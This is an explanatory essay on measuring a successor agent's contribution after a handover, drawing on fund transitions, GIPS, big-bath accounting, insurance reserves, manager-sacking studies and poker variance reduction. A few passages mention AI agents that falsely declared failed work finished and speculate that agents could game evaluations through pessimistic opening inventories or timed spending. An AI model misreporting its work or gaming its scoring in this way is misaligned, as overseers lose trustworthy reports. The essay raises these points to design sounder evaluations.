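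The gap between paper and actual returns can be very large. In *Using Information From Trading In Trading And Portfolio Management*, Leinweber (2002) describes the investment newsletter Value Line, whose recommended portfolio returned 26.2% a year on paper from 1979 to 1991. The company's own fund made the same trades and returned 16.1%. The fund waited until subscribers had received each issue, so its shortfall probably includes price rises that the subscribers caused. Leinweber adds that the true cost of a trade is unobservable because it depends on what the price would have been if the investor hadn't traded, which is a missing outcome of the kind Holland describes.

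Pension funds that replace a manager often pay a specialist transition manager to turn the old portfolio into the new one. *Transition Management* (Daigneau, Malone and Benham, 2026) gives an illustrative report on a $500m transition. Left alone, the old portfolio would have been worth $505.75m at the end of the transition. The new manager's target portfolio would have been worth $505.00m if it had been bought instantly and at no cost. The real portfolio was worth $502.85m.

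The implementation shortfall is $2.15m, or 0.43%. Against the frozen baseline, the change cost $2.90m. The extra $0.75m arose because the target did worse than the old holdings over those days. The transition manager is responsible for the $2.15m, and the new manager, who chose the target, for the $0.75m. A few days' returns are almost no evidence of whether the target was a good one. All these figures depend on the starting moment, so the industry's convention, the T-Standard, uses closing prices on the day before the transition begins.

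### Performance holidays

Without a transition manager, the outgoing or incoming manager has to do the selling. An outgoing manager has little reason to sell carefully, and some owners stop that manager from trading for the last few days so that the holdings don't change. According to Mercer's *Money on the Move* (2021), an incoming manager who gets the old portfolio will "invariably" ask for a performance holiday, a period that doesn't count towards the manager's record.

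The request is reasonable, because a manager hired to run one strategy shouldn't start its record with the cost of unwinding another. Mercer, an investment consultancy, warns owners not to assume that changing managers will cost less than 0.5%, or $500,000 on our fund. Daigneau and colleagues say that measurement against the benchmark typically begins once the portfolio is largely in line with the target.

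The two sources disagree about how well the incoming manager will trade in the meantime. Daigneau and colleagues think its interests are aligned with the owner's, because the quality of the trades will immediately affect its performance. Mercer expects it to take less care than the outgoing manager would. The performance holiday may explain the difference, since it keeps these trades off the incoming manager's record and so removes the incentive that Daigneau and colleagues rely on.

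Even a one-day holiday would prevent an evaluator from measuring our agent's effect, because the agent made its only trade on the first morning. A record that began the next day would open with 40% in A, 40% in B and 20% in C, and the agent's trajectory for the rest of the year would be zero. An owner who grants a holiday should set its end date in advance and keep a separate account of that period, measured against the inherited holdings. FOW's *Measuring transition management*, from the trade press, offers related advice that the client, not the transition manager, should own the benchmark used to judge success.

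### What the reporting standards require

CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards* (GIPS, 2019) are a voluntary code that investment firms follow when they show their records to possible clients. The standards apply to a whole firm, so a firm cannot claim compliance for its best portfolio alone. Much of GIPS concerns composites, which are groups of portfolios that a firm manages under the same strategy and reports together.

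A new account has to join its composite promptly and under a consistent written policy. According to AnalystPrep's *Composites*, a set of study notes, it should in many cases join at the start of the next full measurement period, or later if the assets are hard to trade or the strategy takes a while to carry out. The composite therefore excludes the account's earliest performance, and our agent's first-day trade would fall in that excluded period. The fixed policy at least prevents the firm from choosing a flattering start date for each account.

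Sometimes the client causes the delay. In a case from CFA Institute's *Q & A Database*, based on guidance that applied until 2019, a client promises a firm $25m but sends it in $5m instalments over 18 months. The firm has to consider whether it can carry out its strategy with the money it has received so far.

GIPS take a similar approach to holdings that a manager may not sell. According to training slides from CFA Society Los Angeles, an account counts as non-discretionary and stays out of the composite if the client's restrictions stop the manager from carrying out the intended strategy. Their examples of restrictions include bans on tobacco shares, limits on the weight of a sector and regular withdrawals of cash. An inherited block of unsaleable shares would rarely matter if it made up 2% of a fund, but if it made up half, the fund's return would be poor evidence about the successor's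 strategy.

The standards also limit when a firm can link a newly hired team's old record to its own. Substantially all the decision-makers must have moved, their decision-making process must have stayed intact and independent, the new firm must have the documents behind the figures, and there must be no break between the two records. These rules tie a record to the people and process that produced it. By the same reasoning, an agent that takes over a fund cannot claim its predecessor's record, even though it starts with the same portfolio.

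### Where the frozen baseline misleads

GIPS do not require a firm to compare its portfolios with their old holdings, and that comparison should not be relied on alone, partly because it gives no credit for wisely leaving holdings unchanged. The Thinking Ahead Institute's *Fundamental return attribution* partly addresses this by separating the return from current trading from the return on assets the manager picked earlier. It divides the latter into growth in the companies' fundamentals, such as sales, and changes in the price investors will pay for those fundamentals. If A's sales rose by 30% along with its price, an agent that had written in January that it was keeping A for its growing sales has a decent claim to some credit. The claim is weak if sales were flat and the price rose only because investors were willing to pay more for the same sales.

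The baseline also becomes less useful over time. If A kept gaining 30% a year while B and C stayed flat, the untouched fund would be worth about $236m after five years, with 79% of it in A. Few owners would let a manager run such a concentrated portfolio, yet an agent that had sensibly trimmed A every year would be far behind it. Ferson and Wang call this tendency of untouched weights to move towards the winners "buy-and-hold drift". They found that investors did not move their money in response to the part of a fund's performance that came from this drift, which suggests that investors don't credit the manager for it.

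Hedges, which are positions that reduce a risk, cause a subtler error. Suppose the predecessor had protected the $50m in A with a contract that gains a dollar for every dollar A loses and loses a dollar for every dollar A gains. The contract expires the day after the handover. If the agent renews it and A then rises 30%, the agent ends up $15m behind the frozen portfolio, which contains no renewal. Yet the agent has only continued the predecessor's policy, and the predecessor would have renewed the contract too. The evaluator can fix the baseline by adding a rule that renews expiring hedges.

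Tan also warned about corporate actions, and a share split shows how large the error can be. If A's company replaces each share with two at half the price, a program that doesn't adjust for the split may multiply the old number of shares by the new price. It would value the frozen holding of A at $32.5m at the end of the year instead of $65m, and the agent's contribution would come out as +$29.5m instead of −$3m. Splits are easy to correct once someone notices them, but a takeover for cash is harder because the evaluator has to decide what happens to the money in the frozen portfolio.

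### The reset problem

Trajectory, the return gap and hypothetical profit all use old holdings, but analysts update those holdings at different intervals: after a year, at each disclosure, or every night. The choice of interval can completely change the result.

Suppose A's price was $100 when the agent sold it at the handover, then $101 after a day, $102 after a month, $110 after a quarter and $130 at the end of the year. B's price did not change. Each time the analyst resets the baseline, the agent's current holdings become the new frozen portfolio. The agent made no further trades, so its contribution after the first reset is zero.

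| Baseline reset | Rise in A before the first reset | Agent's contribution over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 1% | −$0.1m |
| Every month | 2% | −$0.2m |
| Every quarter | 10% | −$1.0m |
| Every year | 30% | −$3.0m |

The rows differ only in when the analyst resets the baseline. With daily resets, the effect of selling A is measured only by the first day's price change. The other $2.9m is left out because, after the first reset, both the real fund and the baseline lack the shares the agent sold. An agent trained on the daily figure would learn to focus on same-day price changes.

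Using long intervals doesn't solve the problem. Suppose A falls back to $100 in the second year. With yearly resets, the agent's contribution is −$3m in the first year and zero in the second, for a total of −$3m. With no reset, the contribution is zero, because the real fund and the untouched one are both worth $100m after two years. The yearly figure includes the gain the owner missed but not the loss the owner later avoided.

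To measure the effect of the successor's changes, an evaluator should therefore keep the portfolio as it stood at the handover as the baseline throughout, and choose the closing date before seeing any prices. The evaluator can then use the agent's order log to judge each trade. Let V_0 be the closing value of the untouched inheritance, and V_k the closing value if the agent had stopped after trade *k*. The contribution of trade *k* is V_k − V_(k−1), and the contributions add up exactly to the difference in closing value between the real fund and the baseline.

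Suppose that at the end of the first quarter, with A at $110, our agent had moved $11m from B back into A. V_0 is $115m, V_1 is $112m and V_2 is $114m, so the sale cost $3m and the repurchase earned $2m, for a total of −$1m. The total is easy to check because the agent sold 100,000 shares for $10m and bought the same number back for $11m. The separate figures are less certain because the −$3m depends on a hypothetical year in which the agent never bought back. If the log shows that the agent planned the sale and the repurchase together, the evaluator should treat them as one trade that lost $1m.

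## How should the position be valued at handover and at the end?

In the examples so far, anyone could look up what the holdings were worth. A shop, a codebase or a stake in a private company has no public price, so somebody has to estimate its value at the handover (the opening value) and at the end of the evaluation (the closing value). Mistakes in these estimates go straight into the agent's apparent gain:

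measured gain = (V₁ + e₁) − (V₀ + e₀) = true gain + e₁ − e₀

V₀ and V₁ are the true opening and closing values, and e₀ and e₁ are the errors in valuing them. An opening value that is $1m too low adds $1m to the agent's measured gain, and so does a closing value that is $1m too high. Suppose A, in the fund from our running example, were a private company, and a valuer put the inherited holding at $40m when it was worth $50m. The fund would open at $90m instead of $100m, and the agent's measured gain for the year would rise from $12m to $22m.

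The frozen baseline gives some protection against valuation errors. If the valuer overstates A by 10% at the end of the year, the real fund is valued at $117.2m instead of $112m, and the untouched holdings at $121.5m instead of $115m. The two errors mostly cancel because the agent kept four-fifths of A, so the contribution only moves from −$3m to −$4.3m. The baseline helps much less with a shop, where it is a caretaker's result and the caretaker would have ended the year with different stock and debts.

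Honest mistakes in valuing the position would tend to average out over many handovers. But whoever makes the estimate often gains from an error in one direction, as experience at investment funds, large companies and insurers shows.

### A 25% gain on the first day

Private-equity funds buy companies and hold them for years, so an investor who wants to leave early usually has to sell their stake to another investor on the secondary market. The fund's manager regularly estimates what the stake is worth after debts, called its net asset value (NAV). Buyers often pay less than NAV. If one pays $80m for a stake with a NAV of $100m, American accounting rules let the buyer value it at $100m the same day and report a 25% gain.

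Timothy McGlinn, a critic of the practice, calls this "NAV squeezing". Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report of one-day gains of 1,000% or more, which would mean paying about nine cents for each dollar of NAV. Institutional Investor describes a more modest case, a Hamilton Lane fund that bought stakes at 81% of NAV in June 2023 and recorded a $5.5m gain that day. An unnamed person close to the firm told the magazine that such markups provide about 30% of the gains of funds that buy second-hand stakes. One unnamed source is thin evidence for a whole industry, and the share must vary with how fast a fund is buying. A $1bn fund that spends $100m a year at a 20% discount gets a 2.5% return from markups alone. Once it grows to $2bn, it has to spend $200m a year to get the same return.

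Many of these stakes now sit in "evergreen" funds, which have no end date and let investors join and leave at intervals. Evan Clark, an analyst quoted by Delano, estimates that 40% to 50% of American evergreen funds' assets go into second-hand stakes. Investors who join at the marked-up value overpay if the markup turns out to be wrong.

Hamilton Lane's *Understanding Secondary Valuations in Evergreen Funds* (2026) defends buying below NAV on the grounds that buyer and seller negotiate the price, that sellers have various reasons for selling, and that the price may reflect an older valuation. This is a fair point. A university that needs cash this month may accept $80m for a stake worth $100m, and a buyer who keeps finding such sellers is good at the job. But if everyone else would also pay only $80m, the buyer couldn't resell the stake for $100m and hasn't gained anything yet.

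Suppose the NAV rises to $110m after a year and buyers still want a 20% discount, so the stake would sell for $88m. The gain is 10% if the evaluator uses either the market price or NAV on both dates, but 37.5% if the evaluator uses the price at the start and NAV at the end. An evaluator should therefore value the position the same way at the handover and at the end, and credit the successor with a bargain only when there is separate evidence of one, such as a resale or a competing offer.

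*The Gilded Age Circus is Back in Town*, a critical blog post, says the accounting rule dates from 2009, when the main investors were institutions that rarely sold their stakes early. By 2024, sales on the secondary market had reached $162bn a year. In April 2026, McGlinn and two other critics wrote to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting rules, asking it to reconsider the rule. They argued that market prices are now plentiful and that some differ materially from NAV. FASB told *Institutional Investor* that it would discuss the letter at a future meeting.

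FASB has changed a related rule so that investment funds must consider a contractual ban on selling a share when they value it, according to Deloitte's *FASB Amends Fair Value Measurement Guidance for Investment Companies* (2026). Critics had told FASB that the old rule could overstate NAV and distort both performance and fees, the Journal of Accountancy reports. The change takes effect for years beginning after 15 December 2027 and doesn't address the one-day markup. In September 2026, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, reminded funds of their existing duties in valuing private assets but announced no new rules, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Statement Highlights Valuation and Disclosure Expectations for Private Credit* (2026).

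### Writing down the inheritance

A new manager can get a similar effect by lowering the opening value. Suppose a new shop manager inherits $40,000 of stock, declares $15,000 of it unsaleable and blames the predecessor. If customers then buy all the stock for $40,000, the following year's profit is $15,000 higher than it would have been without the write-down. Total profit over the two years is the same, but the loss falls in a period for which nobody yet blames the new manager. Accountants call an unusually large write-down like this a "big bath".

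Pourciau (1993), in *Earnings management and nonroutine executive changes*, studied changes outside the normal course of succession, such as dismissals. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), in *Financial performance surrounding CEO turnover*, studied changes of chief executive more generally. Geiger and North (2011), in *Do CEOs and Principal Financial Officers Take a "Bath" Separately or Together?*, list both among the studies that found lower income in a new chief executive's first year and higher income soon afterwards. But companies often replace their chief executive because business is bad, which also lowers profits and leads to genuine write-downs. Murphy and Zimmerman thought poor performance explained most of what they saw.

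Geiger and North studied accruals across 9,550 company-years at large American firms from 1995 to 2002. Accruals are accounting entries for income and costs that have not yet turned into cash, such as an allowance for customers who may never pay. They estimated a normal level for each firm from factors such as its industry, size and sales growth, and treated the rest as management's choice. These discretionary accruals fell significantly in the first year of a new chief executive, but not when only the finance chief was new. The next year, they rose significantly only at firms that had replaced both. The rise is more suspicious than the fall, because there is no particular reason for an accurate write-down to reverse.

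*Earnings baths by bank CEOs during turnovers* (Bornemann, Kick and colleagues, 2014) provides a stronger test. It covers 692 German savings banks and 518 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2012. German law gives bank managers unusual freedom to set money aside for general risks. One type of reserve doesn't appear in the published accounts, but the researchers could see it in supervisors' data. They added up all the expenses that managers could adjust, which averaged 0.34% of a bank's assets a year, and estimated how much higher these were in a new chief executive's first year.

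| New chief executive | All banks | Banks with high reserves | Banks with low reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | +0.030 | +0.030 | +0.036 |
| Promoted from inside | +0.017 | +0.015 (not significant) | +0.027 |
| Hired from outside | +0.068 | +0.094 | +0.056 |

The figures are percentages of the bank's assets, so at a bank with €1bn in assets, a new chief executive added about €300,000 to discretionary expenses that would normally be about €3.4m.

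The columns for high and low reserves test the rival explanation that predecessors had set aside too little and their successors were repairing the shortfall. At least for outsiders, the effect persisted at banks that already had high reserves relative to their bad loans, where it should have disappeared if repairs were the only cause. Bornemann, Kick and colleagues (2015) concluded in the journal version, *Earnings baths by CEOs during turnovers*, that repairs explain only part of the effect.

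This is good evidence, but it doesn't rule out honest corrections, even at the banks with high reserves. The measure of bad loans counts only those at least 90 days overdue, so it misses loans that a newcomer may find are about to go bad. Outsiders may also write off more because they have no old decisions of their own to protect, in which case the insiders' figures are the misleading ones. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the size of a successor's write-down whether it was justified. The later performance of the assets is better evidence.

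### Old accidents and new ones

Insurers face the same problem every year, because they often learn what a policy cost them long after they sold it. A driver injured in December may need treatment for a decade. The insurer sets aside a reserve for accidents that have already happened, including those nobody has reported yet, and revises it as the bills come in. Insurers group claims by the year the accident happened, called the accident year, so that these revisions don't distort the latest year's figures.

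Suppose a successor takes over an insurer on 1 January, and the predecessor has left a $60m reserve for past accidents. By the end of the year, payments on those accidents and the new estimate of what is still to be paid add up to $72m. The insurer has also earned $100m in premiums, expects to pay $70m for the year's accidents, and has spent $25m running the business.

| | Accidents before the handover | Accidents after the handover | Whole year |
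|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | none | $100m | $100m |
| Claims | −$12m | −$70m | −$82m |
| Running costs | none | −$25m | −$25m |
| Result | −$12m | +$5m | −$7m |

The company lost $7m, but the successor's first accident year made $5m. The old reserve was $12m too low, so the company's opening value was $12m too high.

This layout also makes a big bath less useful. If the successor had raised the old reserve by $20m on the first day and released the unnecessary $8m a year later, the release would have improved the company's total profit, but it would have appeared in the column for old accidents, where it couldn't make the new business look better.

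The split isn't perfect. A customer who bought a policy from the predecessor in November may crash in March, and the claim counts towards the successor's first accident year. Insurers can instead group claims by the year the policy began, which is better for judging whoever chose the customers. Part of the $12m may also be the successor's fault, if the new team settled old claims too generously. The $70m is also an estimate, and if those accidents eventually cost $78m, the $5m profit becomes a $3m loss. Somebody other than the successor should therefore set the figure and check it again a few years later.

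For other kinds of project, it helps to record when a problem began as well as when somebody found it. A codebase's version history often shows which change introduced a fault, so an evaluator can separate the test failures the agent inherited from those it caused. In a shop, a delivery note can show that the milk was already out of date at the handover.

### Who should write the opening inventory?

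The successor shouldn't write the list of faults alone, because every fault added to it lowers the opening value and makes later results look better. *Big baths around turnovers* (2023) examined 1,227 changes of chief executive at American companies, 440 of which kept the old chief executive on, usually as chair of the board. Big baths were less likely at those companies, particularly where the assets had not looked overvalued. But these companies also tend to be healthier and have less to write off. The study tries to correct for this statistically, but no such correction is fully convincing.

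Letting the predecessor write the inventory would replace one bias with another. Geiger and North cite evidence that departing chief executives may inflate earnings in their last years. *Management Changes, Reputation, and “Big Bath”—Earnings Management* (Sliwka and Nieken, 2015) presents a theoretical model in which outgoing and incoming managers both bias the earnings they report. An AI predecessor may also be wrong about its own work, as were the agents in *SWE-Residual* that declared failed attempts finished.

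All of this evidence concerns people, who have bonuses and reputations to protect. Applying it to AI agents is an untested inference. If developers reward an agent for closing value minus opening value and let it estimate both, training may favour pessimistic opening reports even if the agent never intends to deceive anyone. An agent asked to look for faults may also list doubtful ones simply because it was asked.

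It is safer for the owner to hire an independent auditor before the handover. In a shop, the auditor would count the stock, test the fridge, and list unpaid bills and any orders customers have paid for but not received. In a codebase, the auditor would run the tests, scan for security holes, and save a complete copy of the files. Each fault then needs a price, and the cost of fixing it is usually the easiest price to defend.

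Two auditors working separately can estimate how many faults they both missed. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's faults, so it's reasonable to guess that the second auditor's 15 are half of all the faults, which makes 30 in total. Together the auditors have found 25, leaving about five. The number missed is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, and both auditors will tend to miss the hard ones.

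Whether the successor should see the audit's list of problems depends on what the owner wants to measure. An agent that gets the list can earn credit for repairs but not for finding out what was wrong, which is a large part of taking over someone else's work. To test that skill too, the evaluator could withhold the list until the end, except for anything dangerous, such as faulty wiring. An owner who only wants the shop to do well should hand over the whole list.

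Some faults will still turn up after the handover. When one company buys another, accounting rules give the buyer up to a year to correct its first estimates of what it bought, but only for facts that already existed on the day of the purchase. An evaluator can apply the same rule to the opening value. If a pipe bursts in March because it had been rusting for years, the opening value should reflect the cost of repairing it, but not the cost of damage from a lorry hitting the shop that month.

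### Running down what the predecessor built

A successor can also look good by using up the inheritance. Suppose an agent runs a shop for a year and increases its cash by $30,000. An inspection at the end finds the following:

| Item | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| Increase in cash | +$30,000 |
| Less stock than at the handover | −$8,000 |
| More unpaid supplier bills | −$5,000 |
| Fridge maintenance that the agent skipped | −$6,000 |
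| Orders that customers have paid for but not received | −$4,000 |
| Gain after adjustments | +$7,000 |

The inspector should also count unfinished work that has value. If the agent spent $3,000 on a website that works but won't open until next month, leaving it out would penalize the agent for investing.

Checking the accounts won't reveal all of this. Roychowdhury (2006) distinguishes between managers who adjust accounting estimates, for example by delaying a write-off, and managers who change what the business does to reach a target, for example by cutting research. The accounts of a company that cuts research can be entirely accurate, because it did save the money. The company suffers later, when it has nothing new to sell. A benchmark that scores only the final cash balance, as *CEO-BENCH* does, could in principle reward the same behaviour, since spending that brings returns only after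 the last day lowers the score.

Goodwill, meaning customers' willingness to come back, is the hardest item to price. An agent could raise prices in its last month and collect the extra money before customers leave. To detect this, the evaluator could keep measuring after the agent has stopped. The caretaker routine from the first section could run the shop for another three months, and the evaluator could compare sales in that period with sales in the months before the handover, allowing for the season. The agent shouldn't know how long the extra period is, or it could time its spending around the end of that period instead. For software, the evaluator could ask a standard agent to make the same small changes to the inherited code and to the final code, and compare the time taken and the number of failures. These are proposals, and a real shop's sales may vary too much over three months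 to show anything but severe damage.

The same valuer should do both valuations, using the same method, and shouldn't know which agent was in charge. A consistent bias then distorts the measured gain less. If a shop's value grows from $50,000 to $60,000 and the valuer is always 10% too high, the measured gain is $11,000 instead of $10,000. If only the closing valuation were 10% too high, the measured gain would be $16,000.

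Even careful valuers should give a range. If the shop was worth between $45,000 and $55,000 at the handover and between $55,000 and $65,000 at the end, the agent's gain was between $0 and $20,000. That range may be too wide to decide a bonus. The uncertainty matters less when comparing two agents that started from copies of the same codebase, because an error in their shared opening value cannot change which of them did better.

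## Could the change after a takeover be luck or a recovery that was coming anyway?

An owner who values the position correctly at both ends of the year can still misjudge what caused the gain. Owners usually change managers after a bad spell, and bad spells are usually due in part to bad luck, which tends not to repeat. Results therefore tend to improve after a takeover even when the new manager is no better than the old one, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

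Its size depends on how well one year's result predicts the next. If results vary by about the same amount every year:

expected next result = average + correlation × (this result − average)

The correlation is 0 when this year's result doesn't help predict next year's and 1 when it predicts next year's exactly. Suppose it is 0.2, and owners replace managers who finish 10 points below average. The expected next result is 0.2 × (−10) = −2, or 2 points below average. The typical successor therefore appears to gain 8 points, even though the change of manager had no effect. Likewise, a typical successor who takes over after a year 10 points above average appears to lose 8 points.

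With a correlation of 0.9, the apparent gain would be only 1 point. The problem is therefore serious for funds and football clubs, where luck strongly affects each year's result, and small for a codebase whose tests give the same results every time. To measure how much of a gain would have happened anyway, an evaluator needs similar cases in which the owner kept the manager.

### Sacked football managers

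Football provides many such cases, because clubs play every week and often sack managers mid-season. *Manager to go?* (Bruinshoofd and ter Weel, 2003) studied 12 years of the top Dutch league. Results fell before forced resignations and improved afterwards, but comparison with a control group suggested that results would have improved faster if the manager had stayed.

Ter Weel's 2011 study covered the same league from 1986 to 2004. It compared the matches around each departure with matches at clubs that had declined similarly but kept their manager. Soccermetrics' *Effect of manager turnover on team performance* reports that the change of manager made little difference.

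*Dust in the Wind* (Van Ours, 2026) used bookmakers' odds to allow for the strength of each opponent. A win earns 3 points and a draw 1, so a club with a 50% chance of winning and a 30% chance of drawing should expect 1.8 points. Van Ours added up the gap between actual and expected points over the season, and compared 31 mid-season manager replacements with times when the same club had done equally badly in another season but kept its manager. Results improved by similar amounts in both groups. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Sacking a manager mid-season usually pointless, says Jan van Ours* (2026) reports the same result for eight seasons in England, Spain, Italy, Germany and France. *Special ones?* (2024) applied a different statistical method to leagues in four countries and found little if any benefit from either sackings or voluntary departures.

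These comparisons could understate the benefit of sacking a manager. A board may keep its manager because it knows something the researcher doesn't, such as that three injured players will be back next week. The clubs that kept their managers would then recover unusually fast. Still, a large average benefit would probably have shown up in at least one of these studies.

### Fired fund managers

The same pattern appears in funds. *Performance Changes following Top Management Turnover* (Khorana, 2001) examined 393 changes of manager at American funds between 1979 and 1991. After the change, funds that had done badly improved and funds that had done well got worse. The same happened in Britain from 1997 to 2011, according to *What impact does a change of fund manager have*.

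Regression to the mean predicts that poor funds will improve after a change of manager and good funds will get worse. The theory that managers differ in skill and most successors are average predicts the same, since a fund that loses a star should get worse. Comparing funds with equally good or bad records can separate the two explanations. CFA Institute (2017) summarises a study that controlled for past performance and found little evidence that new managers did better over the next two years. *Top Management Turnover* found that poor Australian funds improved after a replacement, but not because the new managers were better at picking shares.

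Pension plans offer a more direct test, because an investment firm that loses one client usually goes on managing money for others. Researchers can therefore see roughly what the old firm would have earned had it stayed, which was the least certain number in our running example. Goyal and Wahal (2008) studied 3,400 plan sponsors, the employers and other bodies that run pension plans, from 1994 to 2003. Sponsors hired firms that had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but the advantage disappeared after hiring. For managers of American shares, LeCompte reports excess returns of 12.0% before hiring and 0.7% afterwards, using figures from an earlier version of the study. When a sponsor replaced one firm with another, the fired firm would have done just as well. Changing managers costs money, so these sponsors would on average have been slightly better off keeping the firm they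 had.

Regression to the mean may not fully explain the change. In *Choosing Investment Managers*, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2020) looked at how sponsors placed $1.6 trillion between 2002 and 2017. The firms they chose later earned significantly less than the firms they passed over. The end of a lucky run would bring the chosen firms' returns back towards the others', but not below them. Sponsors also favoured firms where they had personal connections, and those firms did no better than the rest and often worse.

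### Do leaders matter at all?

Who takes over can matter a great deal even when the average effect of changing managers is zero. This would happen if half of all successors were much better than their predecessors and half were worse by the same amount.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, looked at the spread of changes in results as well as the average change. They studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, using data from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Because these leaders died rather than being removed, the changes of leader were not responses to bad results. For each death, they compared economic growth over the five years before with growth over the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

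The average change was −0.10 percentage points, which is almost nothing. But the changes varied more than they did at other times, with a variance 31% higher than normal. Jones and Olken turned this figure into an effect size. If successive leaders' abilities are unrelated, their formula reduces to:

leader effect = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

Here σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth (a measure of spread), J is the variance of the changes relative to normal, and T is the number of years on each side. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds 6 × √(0.312 / 5), or about 1.5, points to growth every year. The effect was larger in autocracies, at 2.1 points, and undetectable in democracies.

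Deaths in office are rare, so Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed a test that uses every change of leader. It works as follows:

1. Calculate how much of the variation in results disappears when each leader gets their own average.
2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each country, company or team, keeping the length of each leader's term.
3. Repeat the calculation with the false dates, many times over.
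4. Count how often the false dates explain as much as the real ones.

The shuffling matters because a six-year economic boom will make whoever is in office look good. The first step can be misleading on its own. For example, American mayors' terms appear to explain 61% of the variation in employment, but so do randomly shuffled terms.

For national leaders, the real dates explained 27.5% of the variation in growth, and the shuffled dates explained 24.4% on average. Only 3 of 1,000 shuffles explained more than the real dates. Berry and Fowler estimate from this gap that leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. In six American sports leagues and college competitions, coaches accounted for 21% to 30% of the variation in wins. Chief executives had no significant effect on eight of nine company measures. The exception was cash holdings, and nine independent tests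 have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result by accident.

If owners fire leaders after bad results, the test can find that leaders matter even when they make no difference. Berry and Fowler simulated this using the firing patterns they found in each field. The false alarm rate, which should have been 5%, was between 3% and 8.5%, so the bias was small.

These researchers agree that national leaders affect growth in at least some countries, but they disagree about which ones. Berry and Fowler, like Jones and Olken, found little sign of an effect in democracies. But Easterly and Pennings estimated each leader's contribution separately in *Leader Value Added* and found that autocrats were no more likely than democrats to stand out. Berry and Fowler also argue that many earlier studies that credited chief executives with large effects on their companies mistook long-running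 trends for leadership. Those studies may still be right about some companies, since Berry and Fowler's test can't reliably detect leadership effects that account for only 5% of the variation.

In sport, coaches matter in Berry and Fowler's data, while replacing them achieves nothing in van Ours's. These findings are compatible because coaches can differ a lot, yet a club that sacks one in a panic can still end up with another of about the same quality. If boards only appoint competent people, a test for differences between them may also give a null result, but that wouldn't make it safe to appoint somebody incompetent.

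### How long it takes to recognise skill

Showing that leaders matter in general is much easier than showing that a particular leader is good. Easterly and Pennings call average growth during a leader's time in office "largely useless" as a measure of that leader's contribution.

Berry and Fowler simulated versions of the National Football League in which every coach was equally good. In 62% of them, at least one coach had a first season as good as the best in the league's real history. No real coach's record could be distinguished from luck until he had served five seasons. This comparison allows for people noticing the best record out of many. An owner picking the top agent from a long list should make the same allowance.

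Fund managers usually need longer. The standard measure of their consistency is the information ratio, which is the average yearly active return divided by its standard deviation. A manager who beats the index by 2 points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has a ratio of 0.5. Over *n* years, luck leaves the average uncertain by a standard error of 4/√n points. The t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error, and researchers conventionally want it to reach about 2 before they rule out luck. So:

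t ≈ information ratio × √years

A ratio of 0.5 takes (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years, a ratio of 1 takes four, and a ratio of 0.25 takes 64. These figures are optimistic, because a manager whose true ratio is 0.5 has only an even chance of reaching 2 after 16 years. For an 80% chance, the owner would have to wait about 32 years.

Using monthly returns doesn't help much, because they give 12 times as many observations but the ratio for each month is smaller by a factor of √12, and the two changes cancel out in the t-statistic. The agent in our running example beat its index by 4 points in one year. If such a fund's active return has a standard deviation of 6 points, the t-statistic is 0.67, and an agent with no skill would do at least as well about one year in four.

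### Running the same takeover again

An evaluator can't replay a football season, but can sometimes copy the position an agent inherits, as with code or a simulated business. Running the same agent from that position 100 times may take days, whereas 100 football seasons would take a century.

Averaging the runs removes the luck that differs between them. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can make different trades from the same start and finish with a different return. But averaging does nothing about luck that all the runs share. Suppose an agent's yearly return has a standard deviation of 3 points between runs on the same prices, and its average return has a standard deviation of 8 points between one market year and another. If the evaluator replays a single year *n* times, the standard error of the agent's average is:

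√(8² + 3² / n)

One run gives 8.5 points, 100 runs give 8.0, and one run in each of ten unrelated years would give 2.7. The evaluator would learn far more from the ten runs than from the hundred, but the one market history we have contains a limited number of years. A simulator can generate more, though the results then depend on whether its prices behave like real ones.

Running the successor many times doesn't remove regression to the mean. Suppose an evaluator saves a simulated shop in its worst month, because the predecessor seems to be failing, and runs the successor from there 100 times. If bad luck with customers caused the slump, most runs will show a recovery. The evaluator should also run the predecessor from the same copy and credit the successor only with the difference in results. If the operation can't be copied, the evaluator has to compare it with similar ones that did not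 change hands.

Running both managers through the same events also makes the comparison more precise. If their results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a tenth of the variance it would have if they had faced independent events.

### Subtracting the luck from a poker game

Poker researchers have gone further and subtract luck from each individual result, because luck has an enormous effect in poker. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over several days. It lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was still only on the edge of statistical significance.

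The correction needs a value function, which is a formula or program that estimates how much a position is worth. Whenever a card falls, the evaluator compares the value of the position afterwards with the average over all the cards that could have fallen:

corrected result = actual result − sum of (value after the event − average value of all possible outcomes)

Suppose the value function rates a strong hand at +10 chips and a weak hand at −10, and both are equally likely, so the average rating is zero. A player wins 12 chips with the strong hand and loses 7 with the weak one. Subtracting the ratings gives corrected results of 12 − 10 = +2 and −7 + 10 = +3. The raw and corrected results both average 2.5 chips, but the corrected results are much closer together, so the evaluator needs far fewer hands to estimate that average.

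The value function doesn't have to be accurate. If it rated the hands at +4 and −4, the corrected results would be +8 and −3, and the average would still be 2.5. A poor value function removes less of the luck, but it doesn't bias the results, because the corrections average to zero as long as the odds are right.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, extended this idea to the players' own choices. Good poker players bluff at random, so a program may win a hand because it happened to bluff at the right moment. If the evaluator knows the probabilities the program uses, it can treat each choice like a card. AIVAT also averages over the other hands the program could have held, because an opponent who can't see them would have acted in the same way. The method produced these results over a million games of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a program played against a copy of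 itself:

| Method | Standard deviation, in chips | Games needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 25.96 | 100% |
| Correcting for cards only | 21.29 | 67% |
| Also averaging over possible hands | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

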